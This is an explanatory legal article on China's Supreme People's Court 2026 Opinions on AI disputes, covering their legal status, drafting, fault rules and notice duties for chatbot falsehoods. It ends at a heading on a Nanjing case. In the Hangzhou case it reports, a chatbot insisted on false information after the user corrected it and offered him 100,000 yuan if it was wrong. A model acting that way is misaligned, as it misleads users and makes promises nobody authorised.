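# The Supreme People's Court of China's 2026 Opinions on disputes involving artificial intelligence

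## What the court issued and what legal force it has

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院), issued its Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law (the Opinions). They are guidance for the lower courts and took effect the same day. In 24 articles, the court tells judges how to apply existing statutes when an AI system causes harm, when parties contest rights in AI-related work, and when lawyers or litigants use AI in a lawsuit. China has no general AI statute, so the court relied on laws that mostly cover broader subjects. The preamble to the Opinions lists eight of them, including the Civil Code, the Copyright Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Civil Procedure Law.

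The court described the layout of the Opinions in its press release, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). Articles 1 and 2 contain the political guidelines and general principles. Articles 3 to 11, the longest part, concern torts, the civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim compensation. They cover cloned faces and voices, AI-assisted doxxing, training on personal data, false output from chatbots, price discrimination by algorithm, defective AI products and car crashes. Articles 12 to 16 concern intellectual property: infringement, open-source software, patents, technology contracts and the use of data. Articles 17 to 20 deal with evidence and fact-finding in technical cases, litigants who misuse AI, and crime. Articles 21 to 24 concern the courts' own work, such as preventing disputes, publishing model cases and cooperating with regulators.

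### How the Supreme People's Court directs other courts

In China, the national legislature, the National People's Congress, and its Standing Committee pass statutes. The Supreme People's Court cannot, but it has authority to supervise the lower courts and uses it to send them many kinds of written guidance. Susan Finder, who writes the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, notes in her *Partial guide to Supreme People's Court documents* that the status of these documents confuses people inside and outside China, including practitioners and officials.

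The most formal kind of guidance the court issues is the judicial interpretation. According to a summary of the court's rules by the legal website China Justice Observer, the court's judicial committee, its top internal decision-making body, must adopt every interpretation, which then has legal effect. A court that bases a judgment on an interpretation must cite it. The rules allow five forms of interpretation ("interpretations", "provisions", "rules", "replies" and "decisions"), and "opinions" are not among them.

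The AI Opinions are a judicial policy document, issued as No. 10 of 2026 in the court's Fa Fa (法发) series, whereas judicial interpretations carry the mark Fa Shi (法释). Finder explained in *How the Supreme People's Court guides the court system through judicial documents* (2019) that the Fa Fa mark shows approval by the judicial committee or by one or more senior leaders of the court. The AI Opinions went through the judicial committee, which is the more demanding route. The court's newspaper, People's Court Daily (人民法院报), reported in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) that the committee reviewed the draft article by article and word by word. So the same body that adopts binding interpretations approved this text too, and the Opinions differ in legal rank because of the form the court chose. Finder, in *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's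 Court* (2026), attributes that choice to the fact that interpretations are meant to last and are often slow to draft.

Typical cases, the least formal of these texts, are decided cases that a court publishes as non-binding examples for other courts. Finder reports in *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases* that Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's Court, favours them for announcing policy because they are quicker to produce than interpretations or normative documents.

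| Text | Who makes it | Force | Role in a civil judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding law | Legal basis |
| Judicial interpretation | Supreme People's Court (Fa Shi series) | Binds all courts | Legal basis |
| Judicial policy document, such as the Opinions | Supreme People's Court (Fa Fa series) | Not formally binding, but highly persuasive | Support for the reasoning |
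| Typical case | A court decides it; a court publishes it as an example | Not binding | Example for comparison |

The document's form also affects how it is reviewed. In *司法解释性质文件备案审查的困局与出路*, the legal scholar Nie Youlun (2025) studied documents that resemble judicial interpretations but lack their status. The court cannot file these documents with the Standing Committee for the record, as it does with judicial interpretations, but the Standing Committee is still supposed to review them. Nie thinks this hinders effective supervision, because the documents have a general effect on the courts whatever their formal rank. He proposes that the court register them internally at first and eventually reclassify them or stop using them.

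### Whether a judge may cite the Opinions

A Chinese civil judgment cites the legal provisions on which its outcome rests. Under citation rules that the Supreme People's Court adopted in July 2009, these can include statutes and judicial interpretations but not lesser documents. Article 6 still lets a judge use a lesser document to support the reasoning after checking that it is lawful and valid. The rules are themselves a judicial interpretation, and a German journal of Chinese law printed them in both languages as *Bestimmungen des Obersten Volksgerichts zum Zitieren von normierenden Rechtsschriftstücken* (2012). Wang Jun describes how Article 6 works for the rules and documents of government agencies in *民事裁判援引规章及行政规范性文件的审查义务*.

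Under that distinction, judges may use the Opinions in their reasoning. This is clearer from the court's 2018 Guiding Opinions on reasoning in judgments, which China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Learning How to Write Reasons for Judgment* (2019) introduces to foreign readers. Article 13 of the Guiding Opinions lists the court's normative documents on trial work, other than interpretations, among the materials a judge may use to justify a conclusion.

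If a cosmetics shop ran an advertisement with an AI-generated double of an actress who had not agreed to it, a judge who found for her would cite Article 1019 of the Civil Code, which forbids infringing a person's likeness by forging it with information technology. The judge could also refer to Article 4 of the Opinions, which covers recognisable digital doubles, to explain why a synthetic face counts as hers. The judgment's legal basis would be the Civil Code, so it would stand without the reference to the Opinions.

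In practice the Opinions will probably carry more weight than their formal status suggests. China Justice Observer's *Knowing Judicial Documents in China* (2020) describes the court's non-binding documents as "highly persuasive" for courts nationwide. Lower courts follow them in their judgments, and some local courts add more detailed guidance. A trial judge who departs from the Opinions must also expect an appeal to a court that has received the same guidance.

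It is less clear whether guidance of this kind leaves the law unchanged. In *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the lawyer Zhao gives the orthodox account that such opinions create no new law and only guide courts in applying existing law. In a 2019 post, Finder wrote that policy documents "establish new legal rules", some of which later pass into judicial interpretations and eventually into statutes. Each description fits some of the Opinions. Article 3, which makes fault the ordinary test of liability, repeats the Civil Code. Article 7 extends the Code's notice rule, under which an online service becomes liable if it ignores a proper complaint. That rule was written for material that users post, and People's Court Daily reported that the drafters applied it by analogy to text and images that an AI system generates by itself. Without the Opinions, one court could have adopted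 this reading and another rejected it, but since September 2026 courts have had much less room to reject it. For a company that runs a chatbot, the practical effect is close to that of a new rule.

### Three bases of liability

Most of the Opinions rest on the Civil Code, which has governed contracts, property, family matters and torts in China since 2021. The Code sets out three grounds on which a person may have to pay for harm to someone else.

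The ordinary rule is fault liability, set out in the first paragraph of Article 1165 of the Civil Code. For example, if a jogger reading his phone runs into a woman and breaks her wrist, she can recover her medical costs only if she shows that he was careless.

Under presumed-fault liability, the defendant must prove that they were not at fault. For example, suppose a flowerpot falls from a balcony and injures a passer-by, who cannot know how the residents had secured it. The Code presumes that the person responsible for the balcony was at fault unless that person proves otherwise.

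No-fault liability doesn't depend on whether the defendant was careless. When a pressure cooker explodes because of a defect, the manufacturer has to compensate the injured cook even if it took every reasonable care. The cook still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, so a no-fault claim can also fail.

The second and third bases apply only where a statute provides for them, so the classification of an AI system can decide a case before anyone examines what the system did. The maker of a product may be liable without fault, but a person injured by a service will normally have to prove fault. Sun Haoliang's *规则转译* (2026), a law professor's commentary in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), classifies AI systems by physical danger. A self-driving car falls under product liability because it acts directly on people's bodies and belongings, while a text generator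 produces digital information and does no direct bodily harm. This test works well for those two examples but is harder to apply to software that gives medical advice, where the output is only information and the injury is physical.

### Regulation beforehand, compensation afterwards

Chinese regulators had been issuing AI rules for more than four years when the court released the Opinions. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law-firm survey (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), starts with the March 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, which require a company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise large numbers of people to file the algorithm with the authorities and carry out a security assessment. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning tools that generate text, voices, images or virtual people, followed in January 2023 and extended the filing duty to the firms that supply the underlying technology.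 Interim measures on generative AI services came later that year. Companies have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025 (Xinhua, *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*, 2026), and measures on AI services that imitate human companions came into force in July 2026.

Companies owe these duties to the state, and most of the duties apply before anyone has suffered harm. For example, a firm that wants to offer a voice-cloning app may have to file its algorithm and assess the app's security, and it has to label the recordings the app produces. If a customer then clones a neighbour's voice to spread lies about her, none of those steps compensates her. She has to sue, and the Opinions matter when the judge decides whether the customer, the firm or both are liable, and for how much.

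The roles of regulators and courts overlap somewhat. Regulators also act after a violation. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所), records that the first phase of one enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. Courts can also act early, by ordering someone to stop an infringement before a full trial.

Compliance with the regulators' rules can also matter in court. Article 3's factors for judging fault include the steps that developers and providers took to prevent harm, and a company that assessed its system and labelled its output can cite that work. However, the article does not make a completed filing a defence. Zhao expects courts to consider a firm's technical records and its handling of complaints when they decide on liability, so compliance work done for a regulator may be used years later as evidence in a private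 claim.

### The guidelines and principles in Articles 1 and 2

In Article 1, which is political, the court places the Opinions under Xi Jinping Thought and tells judges to give equal weight to development and security. Article 2 contains three principles that are closer to the questions a judge has to answer.

The first is to put people first. Judges are to guard against algorithmic discrimination and protect people's right to know about automated decisions and to have a choice in them. They are also to make full use of existing law when technology produces conflicts the legislature did not foresee.

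The second is to support innovation. The court calls for an "inclusive and prudent" attitude that encourages exploration and tolerates failure. It also calls for action against monopolies and unfair competition that use AI, and for equal protection for smaller firms.

The third principle is safety. Judges should determine liability according to the actual harm an AI system may do in its setting and the nature and size of the risk. In criminal cases, they should punish deliberate misuse severely, but be cautious with innovative conduct in AI research and use, and convict only where the law already defines a crime.

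Article 2 does not rank the three, and they will sometimes conflict. A judge who tolerates a start-up's failure may disadvantage the person it injured. According to People's Court Daily, members of the committee that approved the text wanted judges to restrain developers' and providers' appetite for profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. But Article 2 contains none of that wording, and a lower court could just as easily quote the article in support of leniency.

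Under the safety principle, the court also tells judges to distinguish general from specialised models, and open-source from closed-source ones, when dividing responsibility among developers, providers and users. Its reason is that these models differ in their technical principles, in how far their risks spread and in how much control anyone has over them. The court does not spell out the consequences, but some can be inferred. The developer of a closed model usually keeps it on its own servers and can add a filter or withdraw the model when complaints arrive. A developer who has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, and whoever adapts one and offers it to the public may be the only party able to stop the harm. Specialisation affects how well a developer can foresee harm. The maker of a tool for reading X-rays knows quite well what a mistake would look like, while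 the maker of a general chatbot has to consider almost any use.

It is still unsettled how much the difference between open and closed models should affect the outcome of a case. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, broadly welcomes the Opinions but lists the limits of exemption for open and closed models among the points on which judges need more workable rules. Article 2 requires judges to consider the difference, but they can still reasonably decide that it doesn't affect the outcome of a particular case.

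## Why the court acted before China had an AI law

China's leaders had been calling for AI legislation for more than a year when the court issued the Opinions. In April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, held a study session at which Xi Jinping asked for faster work on AI laws, regulations, policies, application standards and ethical guidelines. He also wanted systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The court's press release cites this speech first in explaining the background to the Opinions.

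The 15th Five-Year Plan, the state's programme for 2026 to 2030, repeated the call and made part of it more specific. Under the plan, the state is to work on rules for who owns AI output and for the rights and responsibilities of developers, operators and users. The Opinions deal at length with these rights and responsibilities but leave out ownership, because the people consulted on the draft could not agree on whether copyright covers AI output.

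The court also acted because people were already suing over cloned voices and false chatbot answers, and judges had to decide those cases whether or not any statute mentioned AI. Zhao notes that Chinese courts sometimes reached different outcomes. People's Court Daily mentions two well-known cases about "hallucinations", false statements that an AI system makes up. The court found the provider not liable in one case but liable in the other, where the system had invented a criminal offence. The facts may justify the difference, but a company running a chatbot could not easily tell from the two results what the law required of it.

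### What the caseload figures measure

*China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026) reports that Chinese courts concluded 908 disputes over data ownership and transactions in 2025, a figure that accounts of the Opinions usually cite. This was 25.6% more than the year before, which implies about 720 in 2024.

Many of these data disputes may have nothing to do with AI. If a retailer pays a broker for customer records and never receives them, its lawsuit counts as a data dispute even if neither company uses AI. The category probably leaves out some disputes that do involve AI, such as an actress's lawsuit over the cloning of her voice. Data disputes are also a tiny share of the courts' work. Courts nationwide concluded 36.2 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, according to the court's work report of March 2026, or roughly 40,000 for every data dispute in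 the count.

The Beijing Internet Court, a specialised court for online disputes that has concluded more than 245,000 lawsuits since 2018, provides better evidence of a rise in AI cases. China Daily's *AI-related court cases surge in Beijing* (2025) quotes its vice-president, Zhao Changxin, as saying in September 2025 that cases involving AI were "growing rapidly". Most of them concerned copyright in AI-generated works or whether an AI product or service infringed someone's rights. But the court covers only one city and attracts this kind of case. The argument for national guidance rests more on the inconsistent judgments than on the volume of litigation.

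### Drafting and approval

The court set up a drafting group in 2025. *Supreme People’s Court’s AI Policy Document: the Backstory* (Susan Finder, 2026) is the most detailed English account of the group's work. Senior staff of the court's Research Office led the group because the subject was wider than intellectual property, and the Third Civil Division, which handles intellectual property, made a major contribution. Finder infers who led the group from the officials at the September press conference and the bylines on the court's explanatory article.

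The group began with existing policies and laws. To see what judges were struggling with, it then reviewed the most common AI questions on the Court Answers Platform (法答网), where judges put legal questions to more senior colleagues online, and relevant decisions in the People's Court Case Database (人民法院案例库). It also studied foreign legislation and judgments. After that, it asked local courts, AI companies, scholars and government departments for comments.

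The identity of these departments is partly guesswork. The court belongs to an inter-ministerial conference on intellectual property, whose annual plans for 2025 and 2026 assign work on AI rules to the court and several other bodies. So Finder thinks the court probably consulted the Party's propaganda department, the internet, industry and market regulators, and the patent and trademark office. She also guesses that it spoke to the Legislative Affairs Commission, which does legal work for the national legislature.

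The court announced the Opinions while it was still drafting them. In March 2026 Li Jian, head of the Third Civil Division, said that guidance was coming and that courts should meanwhile proceed cautiously and case by case, according to MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes*. The same month the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the legislature that judges had "accurately grasped the 'margin for error' in technological innovation", as Dang (2026) reports in *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care*. On 20 April the court's vice-president, Tao Kaiyuan, confirmed the drafting at a press conference on intellectual property.

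Zhang's phrase fits the account of the drafting given by Shen Weixing, who directs an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua University. In an interview with the state broadcaster (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！*, 2026), he said the biggest argument was over whether rules would hold back technology and industry. He thinks the Opinions address that concern by making fault the general test of liability and exempting some open-source developers.

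The draft then went to the court's judicial committee. Some policy documents go to the court's Party Group instead, and Finder presumes that this one took the other route because it dealt with points of law more than broad policy. The committee endorsed the draft overall but asked for changes. People's Court Daily describes three:

- The drafters added a passage to Article 4 on people who use AI to recreate the dead.
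- They wrote a new Article 20 on crimes committed with AI. The draft already promised severe punishment in its opening principles, but the committee wanted a clearer statement. Finder points out that the article creates no new offence.
- They strengthened Article 17, so that judges now have a duty to guide the parties in producing evidence and to call on experts when a case turns on technical questions.

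### The questions left open

The Opinions contain no rule on whether AI-generated content can have copyright, or on whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted works without permission. Li Jian said at the September press conference that views on both questions had differed widely during drafting, according to *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (Liu Yan, 2026). The drafting group told the committee that AI was still at an early stage and that courts had too little experience with these questions. The committee agreed to the group's proposal to guide judges through published cases and official answers first, and to lay down a rule when conditions allowed.

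A judge who receives such a case still has to decide it. If an illustrator sues a company for training an image generator on her drawings, the court has to apply the existing Copyright Law without waiting for the Supreme People's Court to settle the question, and a court in another province may interpret that law differently. The drafters accepted that risk because they thought a premature national rule would be worse. That is a reasonable choice for a technology that changes this fast, though it leaves the illustrator and the company unable to predict the result.

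The court intends to return to both questions. On the day it confirmed the drafting, it published a plan for its intellectual property work from 2026 to 2030. According to the National Law Review, the plan covers the legal status of AI-generated content and the use of training material, as well as the division of responsibility among developers, operators and users.

### Why a policy document, and why September

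The court could have written a judicial interpretation instead. Finder infers from the court's usual practice that it didn't because interpretations have to last and take long to draft. Her explanation fits this case, since the drafters had agreement on some points but not others and expected to revise their views as cases came in. A policy document allowed them to publish the agreed points and leave the rest.

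The process for an interpretation can also be more open. In September 2025 the court published a draft interpretation of the Company Law with 90 articles and gave the public until 20 October to comment, as Finder noted in an October 2025 post. Interpretations also face outside review by the Legislative Affairs Commission, which may require amendments, as she explains in *Remarks on the Amended Arbitration Law*. The AI Opinions had no public comment period, but they were not rushed, since the court set up the drafting group at least eight months before it released the text.

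Finder guesses that the court released the Opinions on 7 September to coordinate with Xi Jinping's official visit to the United States, where AI regulation was one of the topics, but she notes that none of the official commentary said so. The visit could explain the date at most, because the court had already said in April that it was pressing ahead with the text.

### Where the national AI law stands

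As of December 2026 China still has no general AI law. In 2024 Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and other academics wrote a full draft as a model, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English. The draft sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for the misuse of AI tools. It also answers the two questions that the court left open, by allowing developers to train on copyrighted material in most cases and by protecting content that people create with the help of AI. The draft has no official standing, but it shows that workable answers already existed and that the court's difficulty was disagreement.

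The government says legislation is coming. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised faster work on AI laws, along with safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to the news site ifeng. The Politburo had heard a similar request for speed nineteen months earlier. If the legislature passes an AI law, it will override any conflicting articles in the Opinions, and the court will have to revise or withdraw them. Until then, the Opinions are the closest thing China has to national rules on who pays when AI causes harm.

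### Whether the court made new rules

Acting before China had an AI law raises a question of legitimacy, because the court has no power to legislate. Its 24 articles will affect millions of people who use AI or appear in its output, yet it consulted officials, companies and scholars but not the general public. An AI company could tell the drafters what a strict rule would cost it, while someone whose face was used in a fake pornographic video had no comparable opportunity unless a judge or scholar spoke for them.

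The court replies that it made no law. In its press release, it says the drafters strictly followed the spirit of existing legislation. Sun Haoliang defends a version of this view, describing the Opinions as a "translation" of traditional rules into new settings that adapts them and fills procedural gaps without building a separate system. If that is right, the lack of public consultation matters less, because the legislature has already made the important choices.

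Article 7, on harmful output from generative AI, is a good test of the reply because it covers two situations, only one of which fits easily. In the first, a user deliberately prompts a chatbot to produce lies about a neighbour, and the company does nothing after the neighbour notifies it. Article 1195 of the Civil Code already covers users who commit a wrong through an online service, and Article 7 cites it. The court has added little here beyond examples of what the company should do, such as blocking the prompts.

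In the second situation nobody means any harm. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a local dentist, and it falsely replies that he lost his licence for fraud. The patient has committed no wrong, so Article 1195 as written does not apply. The Code also makes a provider that ignores a notice share liability with the offending user for the additional harm, but here there is no offending user. Article 7 nevertheless makes the company liable if it fails to act promptly after a proper notice from the dentist, without citing Article 1195 for this situation.

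People's Court Daily reports that the drafters drew the analogy because harm from generative AI closely resembles older kinds of online infringement. Judges often reason this way. The dentist might well win even without Article 7, because a company that knows its system is spreading a damaging falsehood and leaves it running looks careless under the ordinary fault rule. The result therefore has a basis in existing law, but no statute had required a company to stop its system from generating something after receiving a notice with evidence and proof of identity. The court chose that procedure and could have chosen another, such as requiring companies to check answers about named people before anyone complains.

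The court's reply therefore holds where a user set out to cause the harm, but only partly where the system produced the falsehood by itself. A public comment period would have been useful for this kind of provision, where existing law permits several answers and the court picks one for the whole country. The court's publicity presents the Opinions as the first document of judicial rules on AI from any country's highest court, which also suggests that the court is choosing rules and not only applying existing law.

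### How Articles 21 to 24 are meant to fill the gaps

The court acknowledges that the Opinions cannot cover every kind of AI case. The last four articles set out how courts should handle cases the Opinions don't cover, and People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) describes these articles most fully.

The Opinions start with prevention. Courts should work with regulators, mediation bodies and experts to settle disputes early, and try mediation before a trial. They should also hold open hearings and use decided cases to explain the law to the public. These aims can conflict, because a mediated settlement may spare an illustrator and an AI company two years of litigation but produces no judgment, and the court needs judgments to learn how to answer its open questions.

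A local court normally hears a case first, but under the Opinions a higher court should take over if the case involves major interests, could establish a rule, or requires a consistent reading of the law. If a novelist sued a model developer in a district court for training on her books, the case would be an obvious candidate for transfer, because the ruling would matter to authors and developers across China. More senior judges would decide it, and their judgment would carry more weight in other courts.

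Such a judgment could go into the People's Court Case Database. Under Article 22, courts are to make full use of the database to apply the law consistently and improve the rules for AI. The database can be very detailed. When Finder searched it for one statute on administrative penalties, she found almost 170 cases, including one about a company that had sold a few bags of unregistered seeds. A similar collection of AI cases would give judges something close to a body of precedent, but it will take years to build.

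The articles also call for cooperation between courts and regulators, which Zhao says extends to the police and prosecutors. Courts already do this in other fields. Finder reports that in the city of Yantai, the intermediate court gives the market regulator examples of decided cases, the regulator checks its own enforcement against them, and the court follows up with suggestions. She cites the administrative law scholar Ma Chao, who argues that such arrangements lack comprehensive procedural rules and outside oversight, which raises doubts about the courts' neutrality. The same doubts could arise with AI if a company challenged a regulator's penalty in a court that had helped the regulator draw up its approach.

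A judge who does not know how to treat an AI-generated image can get an official answer most quickly by asking the Court Answers Platform, because no one has to appeal first. The drafting group named the platform as one of its two main tools for the questions it left open, and Finder writes that official policy is for the platform and the case database to work together as one source of guidance. The court has published some answers, such as a group on administrative litigation that Finder describes, but if an answer on AI and copyright stays unpublished, a judge may follow guidance that the parties cannot read or dispute.

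## False statements by a chatbot: dividing liability among developer, provider and user

### The Hangzhou case

On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about applying to a vocational college in Yunnan province, and the answer included false information about a campus. When he typed in a correction, the app generated further replies saying that the campus existed, then an offer to pay him 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) if the information was wrong. It generated an acknowledgement of the error only after he supplied admissions details from the college's website, and it also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. According to 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), the fullest account of the case, he sued there for 9,999 yuan. A later article in 浙江法治报 (2026) dates the lawsuit to 25 July.

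The court dismissed the claim and neither side appealed. It published the decision as a typical case on 29 December 2025, according to Dai, Li and Yuan (2026) in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* calls the decision the first Chinese ruling that a developer was not legally responsible for a hallucination.

Liang relied partly on the offer of 100,000 yuan, but the judges held that the offer was not binding. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot make a promise or act as the company's agent. The company had not used the model to announce its own terms, and ordinary business practice gave Liang no good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise. The same test might go against a retailer that lets a chatbot handle refund requests, because the retailer would be using the chatbot to tell customers its terms.

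The larger question was which basis of liability applied. If the chatbot was a product, Liang would not have to show that the company had been careless, only that a defect had harmed him. The court decided that it was a service, as the 2023 interim measures on generative AI call it, and not a product in the sense of the Product Quality Law. It gave four reasons:

- A general chatbot has no specific purpose, and no workable quality standard exists for testing it.
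- The information it generates does not usually pose the high degree of danger for which the Civil Code provides no-fault liability.
- The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control the output.
- No-fault liability could overburden providers and hold back the industry.

The point about purpose fits a general chatbot, but a tool that reads X-rays or checks contracts has a specific job and can be tested on it. The point about control could support the opposite result. One common justification for making manufacturers pay for defects they could not have prevented is that they can spread the cost over every sale, while the injured customer cannot. A company with millions of chatbot users can also spread the cost. The remaining argument is about policy, and Xiao Wan, who heads a division of the Hangzhou court, makes it openly in 浙江法治报. Xiao thinks that strict liability this early could have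 a chilling effect, whereas judging fault case by case lets the standard of care evolve.

Under fault liability, Liang had to show that the company had neglected a duty of care, and the court named three such duties. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law forbids. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and do so immediately where a user's major interests are at stake. It must also use common industry measures to make answers more reliable, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, comments that a provider is at fault if its system generates forbidden content, regardless of its efforts to prevent it, but owes only reasonable effort to make answers accurate.

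The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval. The court considered this enough. That seems somewhat generous, because choosing a college arguably involves a user's major interests, and the warnings the newspaper describes were general. But Liang would have lost anyway, because he produced no evidence for his claim that the error had made him miss the chance to apply, and he could not show that the false answer had influenced his decision.

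His claim was also weaker because the losses he alleged, a missed application and the cost of checking facts, were purely economic. The court held that causing such a loss is unlawful only if the defendant breached a duty of care. A person whose reputation suffers has a stronger basis for a claim, because the Civil Code protects reputation as a right against everyone.

### How a judge decides who was at fault

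In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court adopted the same starting point nationwide in Article 3, which requires the claimant to prove fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Article 3 does not classify chatbots, but Article 7 calls the companies that run them service providers and makes them liable for failing to act, which is a form of fault. A separate article, which matters most for cars, covers defective AI products.

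The judge weighs a list of factors to decide whether a defendant was at fault and how serious the fault was. The official text does not rank the factors and mostly leaves open whether each one counts for or against the defendant.

Liability depends partly on the setting. A company that offers a chatbot for medical questions should expect people to act on the answers, while a mistake in a birthday poem hardly matters. Sun Haoliang reads the Opinions as raising the duty of care in medicine and finance while still requiring the claimant to prove fault.

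Autonomy is how much a system does without a person's approval. If an editor reads every AI-written article before a newspaper prints it, the editor can catch a false accusation, so much of the responsibility lies with the newspaper. When a search engine displays AI answers that nobody has read, only the companies behind the system could have prevented the error. A provider may argue that it is less responsible for an autonomous system because it could not predict the output, and the Hangzhou court accepted a version of this argument when it refused to treat the chatbot as a product. But the provider chose to release a system that works without review, so the argument should count for less where an unreviewed answer can do serious damage.

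The judge also considers how transparent the technology and the information about it are. Links to sources let a reader check an answer, and records of how a system works let a court examine what went wrong. The judge then considers the potential risk and how far it extends. An invented criminal record does more harm than wrong opening hours, and it does more harm at the top of search results than in one private chat.

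For developers and providers, the most important factor will often be what they did to prevent harm and what was technically possible, so the standard of care changes with the technology. A company that had no reliable way to filter out invented criminal convictions in 2024 may have no excuse for failing to do so a few years later, when its competitors can.

The last factor is the ability to foresee and control the harm. Zhao's summary applies it to all the parties, but in the Chinese text it applies to users who commit a wrong with AI. A user can foresee the damage when asking for an article attacking a former colleague, but not when an innocent question produces a false answer.

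A user can be at fault without malice. 北京互联网法院's *案例丨AI生成不是免责事由！* (2026), a case report from the Beijing Internet Court, concerns someone who posted a video about a live-streamer's death. The poster had asked an AI tool for a script about the death that encouraged people to look after their health, and then told it to add material from online reports. The script said the streamer had worked 15 hours a day and that the streamer's team had pressed for the broadcasts to continue after a doctor ordered rest. The streamer's agency sued for 30,000 yuan. The poster replied that the AI had written the text from published articles, but the poster had not named or checked those articles and could not show that the statements were true. The court ordered an apology and some compensation. The AI tool may have made the mistakes, but the poster decided to publish them and was best placed to check them.

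These results are sensible, but future ones are hard to predict because the factors are listed without weights. Fang Jianzhong says the standard for finding fault is one of the parts of the Opinions that still need more workable rules. A company cannot tell from Article 3 how much it needs to spend on fact-checking.

### What a notice does

When a chatbot's output harms someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights, a judge applying Article 7 can ask whether the provider received a proper notice and then acted promptly, without first having to examine how the model works.

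Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's Research Office, explained the reason at the September press conference, as Cheng Zijiao (2026) reports in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*. A chatbot's output depends on the training data, the model's parameters and the user's prompt. A provider cannot know in advance what every user will type, and it generates too much text to review each answer. But once a victim has pointed out a particular falsehood, the provider can and should act on it.

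The notice must contain preliminary evidence of the infringement and the victim's real identity. For an invented conviction, the evidence could be screenshots of the question and answer and a certificate showing no criminal record. The victim does not have to supply a web address. Sun explains that the older rule was written for posts that sit on a platform, where someone can find and delete them, whereas a chatbot's answer does not exist until the system generates it.

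This difference removes a safeguard. When someone complains about a post, the Civil Code lets its author reply that the post is lawful. No person wrote the chatbot's answer, so nobody is likely to defend it. A businessman convicted of fraud could send a misleading complaint, and the company might find it easiest to stop the chatbot from answering questions about him. Requiring preliminary evidence gives some protection if companies review that evidence.

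A provider that receives a proper notice must take "necessary measures", mainly to stop generating the infringing content. If a user deliberately sought that content, the provider may also have to block the prompts. Both are harder than deleting a post, because a filter that catches one wording may miss another, and a falsehood can return after an update. In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (2025), Xiong Qi proposes that in copyright cases the necessary measures could include changing the model's parameters when a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content. Article 7 does not settle whether a provider must go that far for a false statement, or whether it is liable if a good-faith repair fails. It also sets no deadline for acting "promptly".

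Liability depends on how the false statement was produced. If the system produced it in response to an ordinary question, the provider alone is liable once it fails to act after notice. A user who maliciously induced the statement is liable from the start, and a provider that ignores a notice becomes liable alongside that user.

The article does not mention developers. Often the provider also built the model, as the Hangzhou company did. But if a travel website runs its help desk on a rented model, the victim will complain to the website, which can filter the answers but probably cannot retrain the model. To recover damages from the developer, the victim would have to prove fault under Article 3. Scholars whom Legal Daily cited in June 2026, including Zhang Linghan, suggest basing each company's duty on how general the model is, how risky the setting is, and how the product works. That would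 suit the travel website, but the victim would have to find out which company controlled what.

### One false story, worked through with dates

Suppose Ms Lin runs a small swimming school in Chengdu. On 12 October 2026 a parent asks a chatbot about her, and it says she was convicted of stealing fees. The parent takes his daughter out of the school. Ms Lin finds out and sends the chatbot company a notice with a screenshot, a certificate showing no criminal record and a copy of her identity card. The company ignores the notice for more than two weeks, and in that time the same answer drives away two more families.

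Suppose instead that the chatbot had no information about any conviction until a rival coach prompted it to write a realistic news report about one. He sends the report to parents on 12 October and uses the same prompts to make a new version on 30 October.

| Date in 2026 | Event | If the system invented the story | If the rival induced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October | One family leaves | Article 7 does not yet make anyone liable | The rival is liable |
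| 19 October | The company receives a proper notice | The company must act promptly | The company must act promptly |
| 22 October | Latest date by which, in the judge's view, it should have acted | The company's liability begins | The company's liability begins, alongside the rival's |
| 30 October | Two more families leave | The company pays | The rival and the company are jointly liable |
| 5 November | The company blocks the story | No further liability if the block works | No further liability for the company if the block works |

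The judge has to choose the date of 22 October because the Opinions don't specify a number of days. Under joint liability, Ms Lin can collect the whole loss of 30 October from the company, which can then try to recover the rival's share from him. If the rival had only forwarded his old report on 30 October, blocking his prompts would have made no difference, so the company could argue that its delay did not cause the loss. In that case, Ms Lin would need to send a separate notice to the messaging service.

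If the system invented the story, the amount of damages could depend on the wording of Article 7. Under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, a platform that ignores a notice shares liability only for the additional harm. Article 7 makes the provider liable for "the harm caused" when a system produces the output by itself. Ms Lin could argue that this includes the family that left on 12 October. The company would reply that it did nothing wrong until it ignored her notice, and that a rule borrowed from Article 1195 should keep the same limit. The company's reading fits fault liability better, but the text also allows Ms Lin's reading.

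### The invented conviction in Nanjing

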